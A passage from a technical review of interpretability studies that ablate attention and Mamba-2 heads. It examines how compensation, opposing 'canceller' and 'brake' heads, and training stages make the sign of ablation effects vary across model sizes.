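| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 184 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0 | 25 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3 | 443 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

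In GPT-2 medium, removing only the five strongest heads had little effect, but removing the other 42 heads in their community eliminated three-quarters of the gain. The result for GPT-2 large is harder to interpret because the ablation damaged far more than induction. Removing its community, which includes a quarter of the model's heads, raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.

GPT-2 small is a clear example of heads compensating for one another. Removing one previous-token head reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing 24 other non-induction heads in the community reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the two separate reductions.

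Wang treats the small losses in GPT-2 medium and large as extreme cases of compensation. These losses are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' results because the two experiments measure different things. Gupta and colleagues removed a similar amount of direct support from each model and measured how much of it the rest of the model restored. Wang removed five heads from every model, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 0.7% in GPT-2 large. If many heads contribute to induction, removing five takes away little, so the harm can be small without any compensation.

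In Gupta and colleagues' terms, Wang measured H but not D. A small H could result from a small deficit or from a large one that was largely repaired. The two experiments also used different tasks and ablations, so ablating the same heads might have different effects in each.

The percentages also make the damage look smaller than it is. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the second copy rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 82% to 54%. That is only 4.7% of the gain because the loss on the first copy is so high, about 12.6 nats. In GPT-2 small, the same ablation cut the typical probability to below 0.1%.

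In Pythia 2.8B, the larger Pythia model, the five heads still accounted for 41.3% of the gain, though they make up only 0.5% of its heads. Pythia 160M is a poor comparison because it could barely do the task even when intact, and its loss on the second copy was 7.33 nats. Removing about the same share of heads had very different effects on Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 large. Measuring the direct contribution of the five heads in both would show whether GPT-2 large compensates for more of the damage or is damaged less in the first place.

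## What happens to heads that respond to two kinds of input as models grow?

The other well-documented sign change between model sizes comes from Jiang and Zhang's study of Mamba-2. They removed the dual heads, which respond to exactly two kinds of token, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. For predictions at the start of a text, removing the dual heads did less damage than removing random ones in the smallest model and more in the largest. However, Mamba-2 heads aren't attention heads. The sign change is also in the difference between the two amounts of damage, so it doesn't show that removing dual heads ever helped.

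### What a Mamba-2 head does

A transformer can attend to every earlier token at each step. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, instead keeps a running memory of fixed size. At each token, it fades the old memory, adds information about the new token and computes an output. The computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the model can't return to a token that has faded from its memory.

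In Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, each layer divides its channels into groups, usually of 64 or 128. Each group is a head and has its own memory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write a head's computation in a form equivalent to this:

h_t = α_t · h_{t−1} + Δ_t · B_t · x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

α_t = exp(−Δ_t · e^A)

Here h_t is the head's memory after token t, x_t is the new input to its channels, and y_t is its output. B_t determines where in the memory the new input goes, and C_t determines what the head reads out. A is a learned number. Δ_t, the timestep, is a positive number that the head computes from the current token's vector. Researchers often call it a gate because it controls both how much the head writes and how much it forgets.

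For illustration, if e^A is 1 and Δ is 0.01, the head keeps 99% of its memory and adds the new input multiplied by 0.01. If Δ is 2, it keeps only 14% of its memory and adds the new input multiplied by 2. A large Δ therefore replaces most of the memory with the current token.

When the head produces its output at position t, an earlier token s contributes with the weight

(C_t · B_s) · Δ_s · α_{s+1} · … · α_t

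The first factor measures how well the current read-out matches what the head stored at s, much as an attention head compares a query with a key. The factors α show how much of that token the head has lost since. Unlike attention weights, these weights don't go through a softmax, so they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

In most transformers, every attention head has its own queries and keys, so one head can look for a repeated name while another looks for the previous token. The heads in a Mamba-2 layer share B and C, the counterparts of keys and queries. Dao and Gu tried giving each head its own B and C and found that sharing both worked best. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) confirms that Mamba-2 uses this arrangement in practice. Two heads in one layer can therefore differ in what information they carry and how quickly they forget it, but they can't look for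 different things.

Chen and colleagues examined eight heads in one layer of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model. Three of them retained the first token at over 99.7% of its original strength after about 8,000 tokens, so what such a head writes at the start of a text can affect everything that follows.

### Specialists and dual heads

Mamba's gates tend to open widest at boundary tokens, such as the start-of-text token and newlines. Jiang and Zhang call this pattern a state sink, by analogy with attention sinks in transformers. They used it to sort the heads, counting how many of the four token classes had an average gate signal above 0.5 in each head.

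Dual heads pass the test for two classes of input, which need not include the start-of-text token. Start-token specialists pass only for that token, and generalists pass for three or more classes.

Dual heads made up 13.4% of all heads (about 77) in the 130-million-parameter model, 26.9% (about 826) at 1.3 billion and 35.4% (about 1,810) at 2.7 billion. The number of specialists hardly changed between the two larger models (251 and 254), so their share fell from 8% to 5%. Jiang and Zhang attribute the large dual share to the shared gate, which makes a group of channels respond together, although randomly grouping the channels of the original Mamba didn't reproduce that share.

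At first, dual heads looked like a distinct type. Jiang and Zhang listed every dual head's average gate signal for the start-of-text token and for newlines, then measured the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. The similarity was 0.90 at 1.3B and 0.89 at 2.7B, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 for the specialists.

Further controls removed most of the contrast. Random heads at similar depths scored 0.82 and 0.86, and generalists scored 0.90 and 0.91. High similarity is therefore common among heads that respond to boundaries. Specialists are the exception, partly because they are defined as responding to the start-of-text token and not to newlines.

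### The change in the differential

Jiang and Zhang removed all the dual heads at once by suppressing their output, then measured the change in prediction loss on the first eight tokens after the start-of-text token. They repeated this with 30 random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads. They used 30 documents each from WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mix of web pages, books and code). The table gives the differentials.

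| Mamba-2 model | Dual heads, share of all heads | Differential on WikiText-2 (nats) | Differential on the Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 13.4% | −2.89 | −1.59 |
| 1.3B | 26.9% | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| 2.7B | 35.4% | +1.14 | +1.00 |

The differential rises with model size on both collections and becomes positive only in the largest model. The intervals at 130M are wide, which Jiang and Zhang attribute to the small number of dual heads in that model. With only three sizes, the evidence for a trend depends heavily on the 130M result, the least certain of the three.

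The specialists show no such reversal. On the same predictions, removing them did more damage than removing random heads at both model sizes and on both datasets. Their differential was +1.12 on WikiText-2 and +1.11 on the Pile at 1.3B, and +1.84 on WikiText-2 and +2.26 on the Pile at 2.7B.

Only the raw change in loss shows whether a model does better or worse without its dual heads. Removing them from the largest model, at 2.7B, raised the loss on WikiText-2 by 2.75 nats. The differential was 1.14 nats, so removing the random sets raised the loss by about 1.6 nats.

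At 130M, the differential alone doesn't show whether removing these heads improves the model's predictions. If removing random heads did no damage, a differential of −2.89 would mean the model gave the right token about 18 times its original probability after losing 13% of its heads. It is much more likely that removing random heads badly damages the small model.

The change in the effect of removing random sets probably accounts for a good part of the sign change. If removing the dual heads neither helped nor hurt the 130M model, removing the random sets must have raised its loss by 2.9 nats, compared with 1.6 in the largest model. That drop of 1.3 nats would account for about a third of the four-nat change in the differential. If removing the dual heads hurt the 130M model, the drop would be larger and would account for more of the change.

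Jiang and Zhang suggest that dual heads partly interfere with these predictions in the smallest model, and that their role separates from that of the specialist heads as models grow. If dual heads did interfere, removing them would improve the predictions, but the differential doesn't establish that it does.

The ablation also removes 13% of the heads in the smallest model but 35% in the largest. At 2.7B, a random set of 1,810 heads is more than half of the 3,310 heads that are not dual heads. Any specialists in that set would increase the damage from removing it and so lower the dual heads' differential. Removing the same share of heads from each model could give a different trend, although the differential would still depend on which heads were in the random sets.

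### Newline predictions do not follow the same trend

Jiang and Zhang repeated the test on predictions where the next token is a newline. The results are differentials in nats:

| Heads removed | 1.3B, WikiText-2 | 1.3B, Pile | 2.7B, WikiText-2 | 2.7B, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-token specialists | +3.11 | +0.75 | +7.42 | +1.57 |
| Dual heads | −1.08 | −0.21 | −5.79 | +0.53 |

On the Pile, the dual heads' differential changes from negative to positive, as it did for predictions after the start-of-text token. On WikiText-2, it becomes much more negative, at −5.79 (95% interval −6.25 to −5.33), and measurement noise is unlikely to explain the drop.

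Most of that −5.79 comes from removing the random sets. Removing the dual heads lowered the newline loss by 0.87 nats, so removing the random sets must have raised it by about 4.9. The dual heads' harm is still negative, since the right token became about 2.4 times as probable without them, but the differential greatly overstates the benefit of removing them.

The benefit of removing the dual heads also depends on the specialists being present. Removing the specialists alone raised the newline loss on WikiText-2 by 7.50 nats, and removing both groups raised it by 9.36. So once the specialists were gone, removing the 1,810 dual heads raised the loss by a further 1.86 nats, even though these heads are slightly harmful when the specialists are working.

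Jiang and Zhang suggest that results differ between the collections because newlines are more regular in WikiText-2. Its articles open and break into paragraphs in a consistent way, so a model could learn to link newlines with the start of a text. In the Pile, a newline may end a line of code, an item in a list or a line of poetry. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

Another apparent effect of size also appeared only on WikiText-2. This time, Jiang and Zhang replaced the gate values of heads and channels that specialise in newlines with their averages, in two original Mamba models and two Mamba-2 models. On WikiText-2, the differential for newline predictions fell from +0.58 to −0.05, −0.15 and −0.58 across the four models. On the Pile, all four values lay between −0.002 and +0.04. Even the WikiText-2 result doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design.

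The name "start-token specialists" is also misleading. At 2.7B on WikiText-2, removing these heads damaged newline predictions far more than predictions after the start-of-text token, relative to removing random heads. On the Pile, it damaged predictions after the start-of-text token somewhat more. A head whose gate responds to one kind of token can therefore matter just as much for another.

Their positive newline differential isn't completely robust either. Jiang and Zhang recalculated it at five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 for both models and both collections, and it was positive in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was the 1.3B model on WikiText-2, where lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changed the differential from +3.11 to −1.70.

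### Different sets of heads can do similar damage

If the specialists alone handled boundary tokens, removing a different set of heads should do less damage. Jiang and Zhang compared them with an equal number of heads chosen for their high activations. The two sets shared only 11 heads at 1.3B and 13 at 2.7B. The table gives their differentials in nats on WikiText-2:

| Heads removed | 1.3B, after start token | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, after start token | 2.7B, newline |
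|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (251 and 254 heads) | +0.81 | +1.76 | +1.70 | +6.79 |
| High-activation heads (251 and 254) | +3.22 | +8.24 | +2.40 | +7.34 |
| Heads in both sets (11 and 13) | +1.02 | +1.21 | +1.26 | +3.40 |
| Specialists not in the other set (240 and 241) | −1.11 | −1.29 | +0.82 | +6.58 |

Removing the high-activation heads did at least as much damage as removing the specialists in every column. The difference was large at 1.3B. At 2.7B, the intervals for newline predictions overlap, so the two sets had similar effects. Someone who found only one of these sets could easily conclude that it was the mechanism for handling boundary tokens.

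In the 1.3B model, the specialists' positive differentials depended on the 11 shared heads. Without them, the other 240 specialists mattered less than random heads for both kinds of prediction, so a few heads can determine both the sign and the size of the result for a set of 251. In the 2.7B model, the specialists other than the shared heads still had a large effect, especially on newline predictions.

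The choice of random heads adds uncertainty too. The 1.3B specialists had a newline differential of +3.11 in the earlier comparison and +1.76 in this one. Both comparisons used the same specialists, model and text collection, so the two values probably differ because of which random heads the researchers drew.

### Why the dual heads can look more important than the specialists

Under a different intervention, which acts on the heads' gates, the dual heads appeared to matter far more than the specialists. On WikiText-2, removing the dual heads raised the loss after the start-of-text token by 10.33 nats at 1.3B, compared with 2.13 for the specialists, a ratio of 4.8. At 2.7B, the increases were 17.07 and 2.66 nats, a ratio of 6.4. The ratios on the Pile were similar (4.8 and 5.7).

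The dual set also has 3.3 times as many heads as the specialist set at 1.3B and 7.1 times as many at 2.7B. Damage per head was about 1.5 times as large for dual heads as for specialists at 1.3B, and slightly smaller at 2.7B. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the large total damage comes from the size of the set and doesn't show that dual heads are individually important.

The threshold also matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the 1.3B model increased the number of dual heads from 826 to 939, but the damage from removing them fell from 10.33 to 4.56 nats. The number of specialists rose to 434, and removing them did nearly as much damage (4.29 nats). Set size can't explain why removing more dual heads did less damage, so the result depends on exactly which heads count as dual.

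We also learn little from changes of 10 or 17 nats about what the heads normally do. A model that guessed uniformly among roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. An ablation that adds 17 nats to the loss makes the model worse than guessing, which suggests its computation has broken down.

A retrieval test gives clearer evidence that the specialists matter. Jiang and Zhang hid information in texts of about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and asked the 2.7B model to recall it. The intact model always succeeded. It always failed without the specialists, but removing the same number of random heads left its accuracy at 100%. Removing all the dual heads cut accuracy to 40% on the shorter texts and 27% on the longer ones. However, this removed over a third of the model's heads, and the test had no random control of that size, so it's unclear whether dual heads are especially useful for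 recall.

### Dual heads in Pythia

As a control, Jiang and Zhang looked for the same patterns in four Pythia transformers, with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Attention heads have no timestep gate, so Jiang and Zhang measured how strongly each head attends back to the start-of-text token from each class of boundary token, using 0.10 as the threshold for strong attention. A dual head in Pythia is one that attends strongly to the start-of-text token from exactly two classes of boundary token.

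Only 2% to 12% of heads in each model met this definition, compared with 27% to 35% in the two larger Mamba-2 models. Removing them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, or a factor of about 1.2 in the probability of the right token. Jiang and Zhang consider this effect to be at the noise level.

The control was sensitive to ablation. Removing the Pythia heads that attended strongly to the start of the text did more damage in all four models than removing random heads. On WikiText-2, their differential was +0.59 nats at 160M, +1.25 at 410M, +2.22 at 1.4B and +1.58 at 2.8B, and values on the Pile were similar. The differential rose with size up to 1.4B and then fell, but it never changed sign.

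The sign change in dual heads is therefore a finding about Mamba-2 and shouldn't be applied to transformers. In Pythia, dual heads of this kind are too rare and have too little effect to provide a similar result. The sign change also doesn't support the retrieval-head result, which is about transformer heads that copy a name and is based on the harm to the answer margin.

The control has limits. Removing Pythia's dual sets would probably do less damage even if each head mattered as much as in Mamba-2, because the sets are smaller. The two definitions also measure different things. A gate that opens at a newline changes what a Mamba-2 head stores there, while an attention head that looks back from a newline reads information stored at an earlier token. Pythia might contain heads that respond to two kinds of input in some other way, such as the transformer heads that do unrelated jobs in different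 texts, and this test would miss them.

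## Do heads that oppose the right answer appear at every model size?

Jiang and Zhang removed Mamba-2's dual heads only as a set, so their results can't show whether all the heads affect the right answer's score in the same direction. Some may raise it while others lower it. If so, the effect of removing the set depends on the balance between the two kinds, and it can change sign between model sizes even if no head changes its role.

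Suppose a researcher picks 14 heads from each of two models because they attend to the right kind of token. Removing a head that helps costs 0.10 logits of answer margin, removing one that opposes the answer gains 0.15, and the effects add up. These numbers are invented:

| Invented example | Heads that help | Heads that oppose | Harm from removing all 14 (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 | 6 | 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 |
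| Large model | 10 | 4 | 1.00 − 0.60 = +0.40 |

Each kind of head does the same thing in the small and large models. Only the mix of kinds changes, so the last column alone makes these heads appear to interfere in the small model and help in the large one.

A changing mix of supporting and opposing heads can't explain the retrieval-head result, because Gupta and colleagues removed only heads that directly supported the right name. It could explain the result for dual heads, because Jiang and Zhang chose those by how their gates respond, regardless of their effect on the prediction. Testing this would require measuring the sign of each head's effect before grouping the heads. Two recent studies have done this in transformers, and both found heads that oppose the right answer at every size they examined.

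### Writers and cancellers

Researchers often choose heads by ablating each one and ranking them by the absolute size of the effect, so a head that adds 0.3 logits to the margin ranks the same as one that subtracts 0.3. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* keeps the sign, calling heads that push toward the right answer "writers" and heads that push away from it "cancellers".

The study's prompts contain four worked examples and a question, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". Here the hidden rule is that the label is A when the two digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. The study calls a rule hierarchical if it compares the digits with a threshold or with each other, and modular if it depends on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The main experiments tested Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B on both kinds of rule, giving six combinations of model and task.

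An initial screen on 192 prompts estimated each head's signed direct contribution to the margin and compared it with the contribution when the labels were shuffled. The shortlist for each combination had between 12 and 23 heads.

The study then used path patching to separate writers from cancellers. It took 200 pairs of prompts that end in the same question but follow different rules, and patched each shortlisted head's output from one prompt into the other, along the direct path to the logits only. It divided the resulting change in margin by the total change from switching the rule. A head counted as a writer if this share was at least +5% and as a canceller if it was −5% or lower. This left 11 to 15 heads in each combination, with 54 writer labels and 27 canceller labels overall.

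Splitting any set of heads by sign will make the two halves look opposed on the prompts used for the split. The study therefore fixed the labels and removed each group on 500 new prompts. The table gives the harm from zero ablation in nats of margin (equivalent to logits when the answers are single tokens):

| Task and Pythia model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
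| Hierarchical, 410M | 0.25 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 0.56 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 0.32 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | 0.39 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 0.49 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

In the 410M model on hierarchical rules, removing all 14 heads did not change the margin, although one group of these heads raises it by 0.25 nats and another lowers it by 0.29. A researcher who tested only the whole set would have concluded that it didn't matter.

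An earlier version of the paper also reports a sign-shuffle test, which kept the same heads but randomly reassigned the writer and canceller labels 10,000 times and measured the gap between the two groups' effects. The real labels gave a larger gap than 95% of the random ones in five of the six combinations, all except the modular task at 1.4B (p = 0.10). In another control, heads from outside the selected set, split by sign in the same way, also partly cancelled one another in 77% of draws. Partial cancellation is therefore weak evidence of two special groups, and the separation on new prompts is much better evidence.

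The models could barely do the tasks, choosing the right one of two possible answers 55% to 61% of the time. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 points, but with 500 prompts only the largest gain is clearly different from zero. Under mean ablation, one of the gains disappeared. Mean-ablating the writers lowered the margin on modular rules but raised accuracy at all three sizes, from 54.6% to 63.4% at 1B. The writer and canceller labels therefore predict changes in the average margin better than changes in accuracy.

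On hierarchical rules, the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects included 64% of the cancellers but only 4% of the writers. On modular rules, the top 20 included 8% of the cancellers and 59% of the writers. If the ranking can shift this much between two tasks with the same format, it can presumably also shift between two model sizes. A researcher who compared the top-ranked heads would then be comparing mostly cancellers in one model with mostly writers in the other.

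The criticism doesn't apply to every study of function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues' score and Yin and Steinhardt's version of it are both signed, so a head that lowers the probability of the right answer ranks at the bottom. The paper also doesn't show that its writers and cancellers are the heads those scores would select.

### The same head can support one answer and oppose another

The effect of removing each group keeps its sign when the rule changes. At all three sizes, the study removed the cancellers found on hierarchical rules and tested the model on modular ones, then did the reverse. Removing cancellers raised the margin in all six tests, and removing writers lowered it.

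The signs were less stable on tasks that use words. The study tested the heads labelled in Pythia 410M on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Removing the six hierarchical cancellers raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 on capitals but lowered it by 1.56 on opposites, so the group strongly supported the answer on opposites. Head 4 in layer 11, the strongest canceller in that model on both rule families, slightly supported the answer on opposites and had almost no effect on capitals.

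This head's output depends on what it reads. In the study's hierarchical prompts, shuffling which token's value went with which attention weight removed 82% of the head's push against the right label. A head that added the same unhelpful vector every time would have lost none of it. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's effect on a particular task, so comparisons across model sizes have to use the same task.

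### The balance across six Pythia sizes

The earlier version of the paper repeated the experiment on nine more combinations of model and rule family. Six of these used Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B on both rule families, and the other three used Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 medium on modular rules only. In all 15 combinations, removing writers lowered the margin and removing cancellers raised it. Twelve also met the study's stricter criteria, which required each group to shift the margin by at least 0.10 nats with an interval that excluded zero. The October 2026 version covers only the six original combinations, so the results for larger models deserve less weight.

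They are still the closest thing to a real case of the invented example. The table gives the harm from mean ablation in nats:

| Pythia model | Hierarchical: writers | Hierarchical: cancellers | Hierarchical: both | Modular: writers | Modular: cancellers | Modular: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.34 | −0.29 | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| 1B | 0.44 | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.25 |
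| 1.4B | 0.37 | −0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| 2.8B | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| 6.9B | 0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12B | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

Removing both groups together hurts the three smaller models on both tasks. It has almost no effect on the three larger models, and it slightly helps the 12B model on modular rules. The effect of removing either group alone doesn't change sign at any size. But the writers' effect shrinks to about a third of its value in the 410M model, while the cancellers' effect has no steady trend, so the combined effect falls to near zero in the larger models.

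This trend is the opposite of the one in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, where removal helped the smaller models and hurt the larger ones. The heads and tasks are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that the sign of the effect of removing a mixed group has no fixed relation to model size. The combined effects in the larger models are also too close to zero for their signs to mean much, except at 12B on modular rules. Tests on the larger models used 150 to 200 prompts instead of 500.

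### Readers and brakes in four sizes of Qwen3

Much larger groups of opposing heads appear when models classify sentences. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "The omelet was folded over melted cheese -> foo", and then a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, upper-layer heads called readers attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of examples that resemble the new sentence. Other heads, called brakes, write against the label the model has just seen.

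Removing 20 readers from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Gao and Gao chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

Removing any single brake has little effect on the margin. In Qwen3-4B, removing the strongest one raises the margin by 0.13 nats. In Llama 3.2 3B, no head that Gao and Gao tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats on its own, but removing the 24 heads that ranked as the strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats. A researcher who ablated heads only one at a time might therefore have missed that model's brakes.

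The brakes seem to correct a bias toward recent examples. Readers attend more to examples near the end of the prompt, and without the brakes the model favours whichever label came last. To test this, Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-4B further on prompts with many examples, where favouring the last label hurts performance, and expected the brakes to strengthen. They did not, since removing them afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after similar training on prompts with few examples. It therefore remains unclear how models acquire their brakes.

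Gao and Gao then looked for readers and brakes in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They removed the heads in the upper half of each model one at a time, on 384 prompts. Here a reader is any head whose removal reliably lowers the margin, and a brake is any head whose removal reliably raises it. One set of prompts used arbitrary labels, another used meaningful labels like "animal" and "food", and a third swapped the meaningful labels, so that the examples attached "food" to sentences about animals.

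Swapping the labels separates the influence of the examples in the prompt, R, from the influence of the label words' ordinary meanings, P. The margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with swapped labels, because swapping makes the two influences oppose each other. At 8B the margins were 6.74 and 1.05 nats, so R is half their sum, 3.90, and P is half their difference, 2.85. Gao and Gao also counted the heads whose removal raises P, and call them brakes on word meaning.

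| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Readers' summed harm (nats) | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Brakes' summed harm (nats) | −0.82 | −1.21 | −3.76 | −3.27 |
| Brakes on word meaning | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Summed rise in P without them (nats) | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |
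| Margin with swapped labels (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Readers and brakes are present at every size. Earlier work found that small models tend to answer according to what a label word means, while large ones follow the examples even when the labels are swapped. Gao and Gao explain this difference without any new component. In the 0.6B model, R and P are about equal, so they cancel when the labels are swapped. R grows faster than P as models get larger, and the brakes on word meaning hold back 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats in the four models.

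That last trend may appear only because everything in the larger models' margins is growing. P itself grows from 1.10 to 2.85 nats, so the brakes' summed effect is 1.6 times P in the smallest model and 1.4 times P in the largest. The number of brakes rises from 23 to 74, but their share of the heads tested stays at about 8% up to 4B and reaches 12% at 8B.

Adding up single-head effects can also be misleading. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, the individual effects of a group of heads summed to only 0.01 nats of harm, but removing those heads together did 0.36 nats of harm. Gao and Gao removed whole groups of brakes only in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the table gives sums for the other sizes, and removing all the brakes at once could have a different effect.

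### What did not replicate at 4B

Gao and Gao predicted that the total effect of the heads that oppose the right answer would rise with each increase in model size. It rose up to 4B and then fell at 8B, where fewer heads passed the test.

Their other failed prediction at 4B concerns what they call the gate. When no label in the prompt repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing. When a label does repeat, a particular direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt shifts the readers' attention to the labels. Gao and Gao located this direction separately in each model and added it to prompts without repeated labels, at the strength the model itself uses. This raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6B, 0.95 at 1.7B and 1.11 at 8B, but by only 0.25 at 4B, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.62.

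The 4B model does have the gate. Doubling the strength raised the margin by 0.78 nats, and removing the direction from prompts with repeated labels lowered it by 0.72, about as much as at 1.7B. The 4B model also already had a positive margin on prompts without repeats. Still, the ordinary strength had a clear effect at the other three sizes but not at 4B, which lies between two of them. A study comparing only the 1.7B and 4B models might have reported that the gate weakens as models grow.

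Unexpectedly, heads in the same position often had the same role in different models. The five strongest readers have the same layer and head numbers in the 4B and 8B models, as do the five strongest brakes. The 0.6B and 1.7B models share their two strongest brakes. Head numbers don't normally correspond between models, so a match this close suggests that these models are related in some way. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the cause is the starting parameters, the order of the training data or the task.

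### A suppressing head whose removal hurts

Brakes and cancellers have negative harm, since removing them raises the margin. But a head that lowers the wrong answer's score can be one of the most useful heads in the model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such heads in Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B on the indirect-object task, where the wrong answer is the repeated name.

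They mean-ablated every head in each trained model and picked the one whose ablation reduced the margin most. All three heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name and lower that name's logit. Ablating the chosen head reduced the margin by 2.66 logits at 160M (about 70% of the intact margin), 1.76 at 410M (57%) and 1.59 at 1B (49%). The models still chose the right name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, respectively, so other components also contribute, and removing one head seems to do less damage as models grow.

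The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small have the opposite effect on the same task because they suppress the correct name. Labels such as "suppressor" and "brake" therefore don't show whether removing a head helps or hurts unless they also specify which token the head suppresses.

### The below-chance dip in training

Dahiya and Blondin also traced these heads back to a period in training when the models did worse than chance. A model that ignores sentence structure should pick the right one of the two names about half the time. Pythia 160M began near that level, fell to 32% by step 2,000 of 143,000, and then recovered to nearly perfect accuracy. The 410M model was also at its worst at step 2,000, and the 1B model at step 1,000. During the same period, the 160M model's prediction loss on ordinary text kept improving, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the drop in accuracy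 was not visible in the average loss.

The dip recurs across training runs. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine other copies of the 160M model, each trained with a different random seed, data order or starting point. All nine fell below chance, averaging 27.7%.

Their explanation is that the models learn to copy a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. To test the first half of this, they looked for heads that made the answer worse at the lowest point. On separate prompts, they replaced those heads' outputs with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name. The margin rose by 0.80 logits at 160M, 0.29 at 410M and 0.38 at 1B. Because the replacement was an average over many names, it couldn't have helped by inserting a particular competing name.

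An experiment tested whether these heads copy names by changing only the information they received from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name there. The heads' output then shifted toward the substituted name in every model. The output of a head that just happened to favour the wrong answer would not have shifted this way.

Dahiya and Blondin also examined the suppressing head at the same early stage. In the 160M model, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and hardly affected the logits. A thousand steps later, as accuracy began to recover, it put 85% of its attention there. They then copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices from the finished model into the early one, changing nothing else. The margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85 at 160M, from −0.70 to +1.88 at 410M and from −0.54 to +0.98 at 1B. This closed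 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and finished models, which is strong evidence that the missing suppression is part of the cause, though not all of it.

Disrupting the same information can have opposite effects at two stages of training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with a random vector of equal length, Pythia 160M's margin rose by 0.92 logits at the point in training where it was lowest, and fell by 4.13 in the finished model. A related replacement changed the margin by +0.84 and −4.12 at 6.9B, and by +0.43 and −3.96 at 12B. The effect also changed sign in OLMo 1B, though the early effect was only +0.04.

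This sign change happens within each model as it trains, at sizes from 160M to 12B. It can't directly explain a difference between finished Pythia models, which are all long past the dip. But a comparison between a small, fully trained model and a large, undertrained one could show a reversal unrelated to size. The account of copying and suppressing heads covers only the three smaller models, and Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to correct, or the order may come from the training text.

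### Removing a few heads to improve a model

If some heads oppose the right answer, removing them should sometimes make a model better at a real task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested this in three models of about 3 billion parameters. For each model and task, they zeroed every head in turn on one set of questions and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of those ten, chose the best and measured it on different questions. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent:

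| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.40 → 83.50 | 82.57 → 84.92 | 75.75 → 77.05 | 50.40 → 52.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.50 → 90.90 | 80.21 → 82.35 | 75.02 → 76.66 | 60.40 → 62.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.00 → 74.30 | 78.72 → 81.25 | 71.64 → 73.78 | 47.80 → 53.00 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. Removing at most three heads gave SmolLM3 131 more right answers out of 1,000 arithmetic questions. Most of the other gains are between one and three points, and some of those could be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to raise accuracy in all 12 cases. Choosing the heads on separate questions rules out the possibility that the search just found a combination that suited the test.

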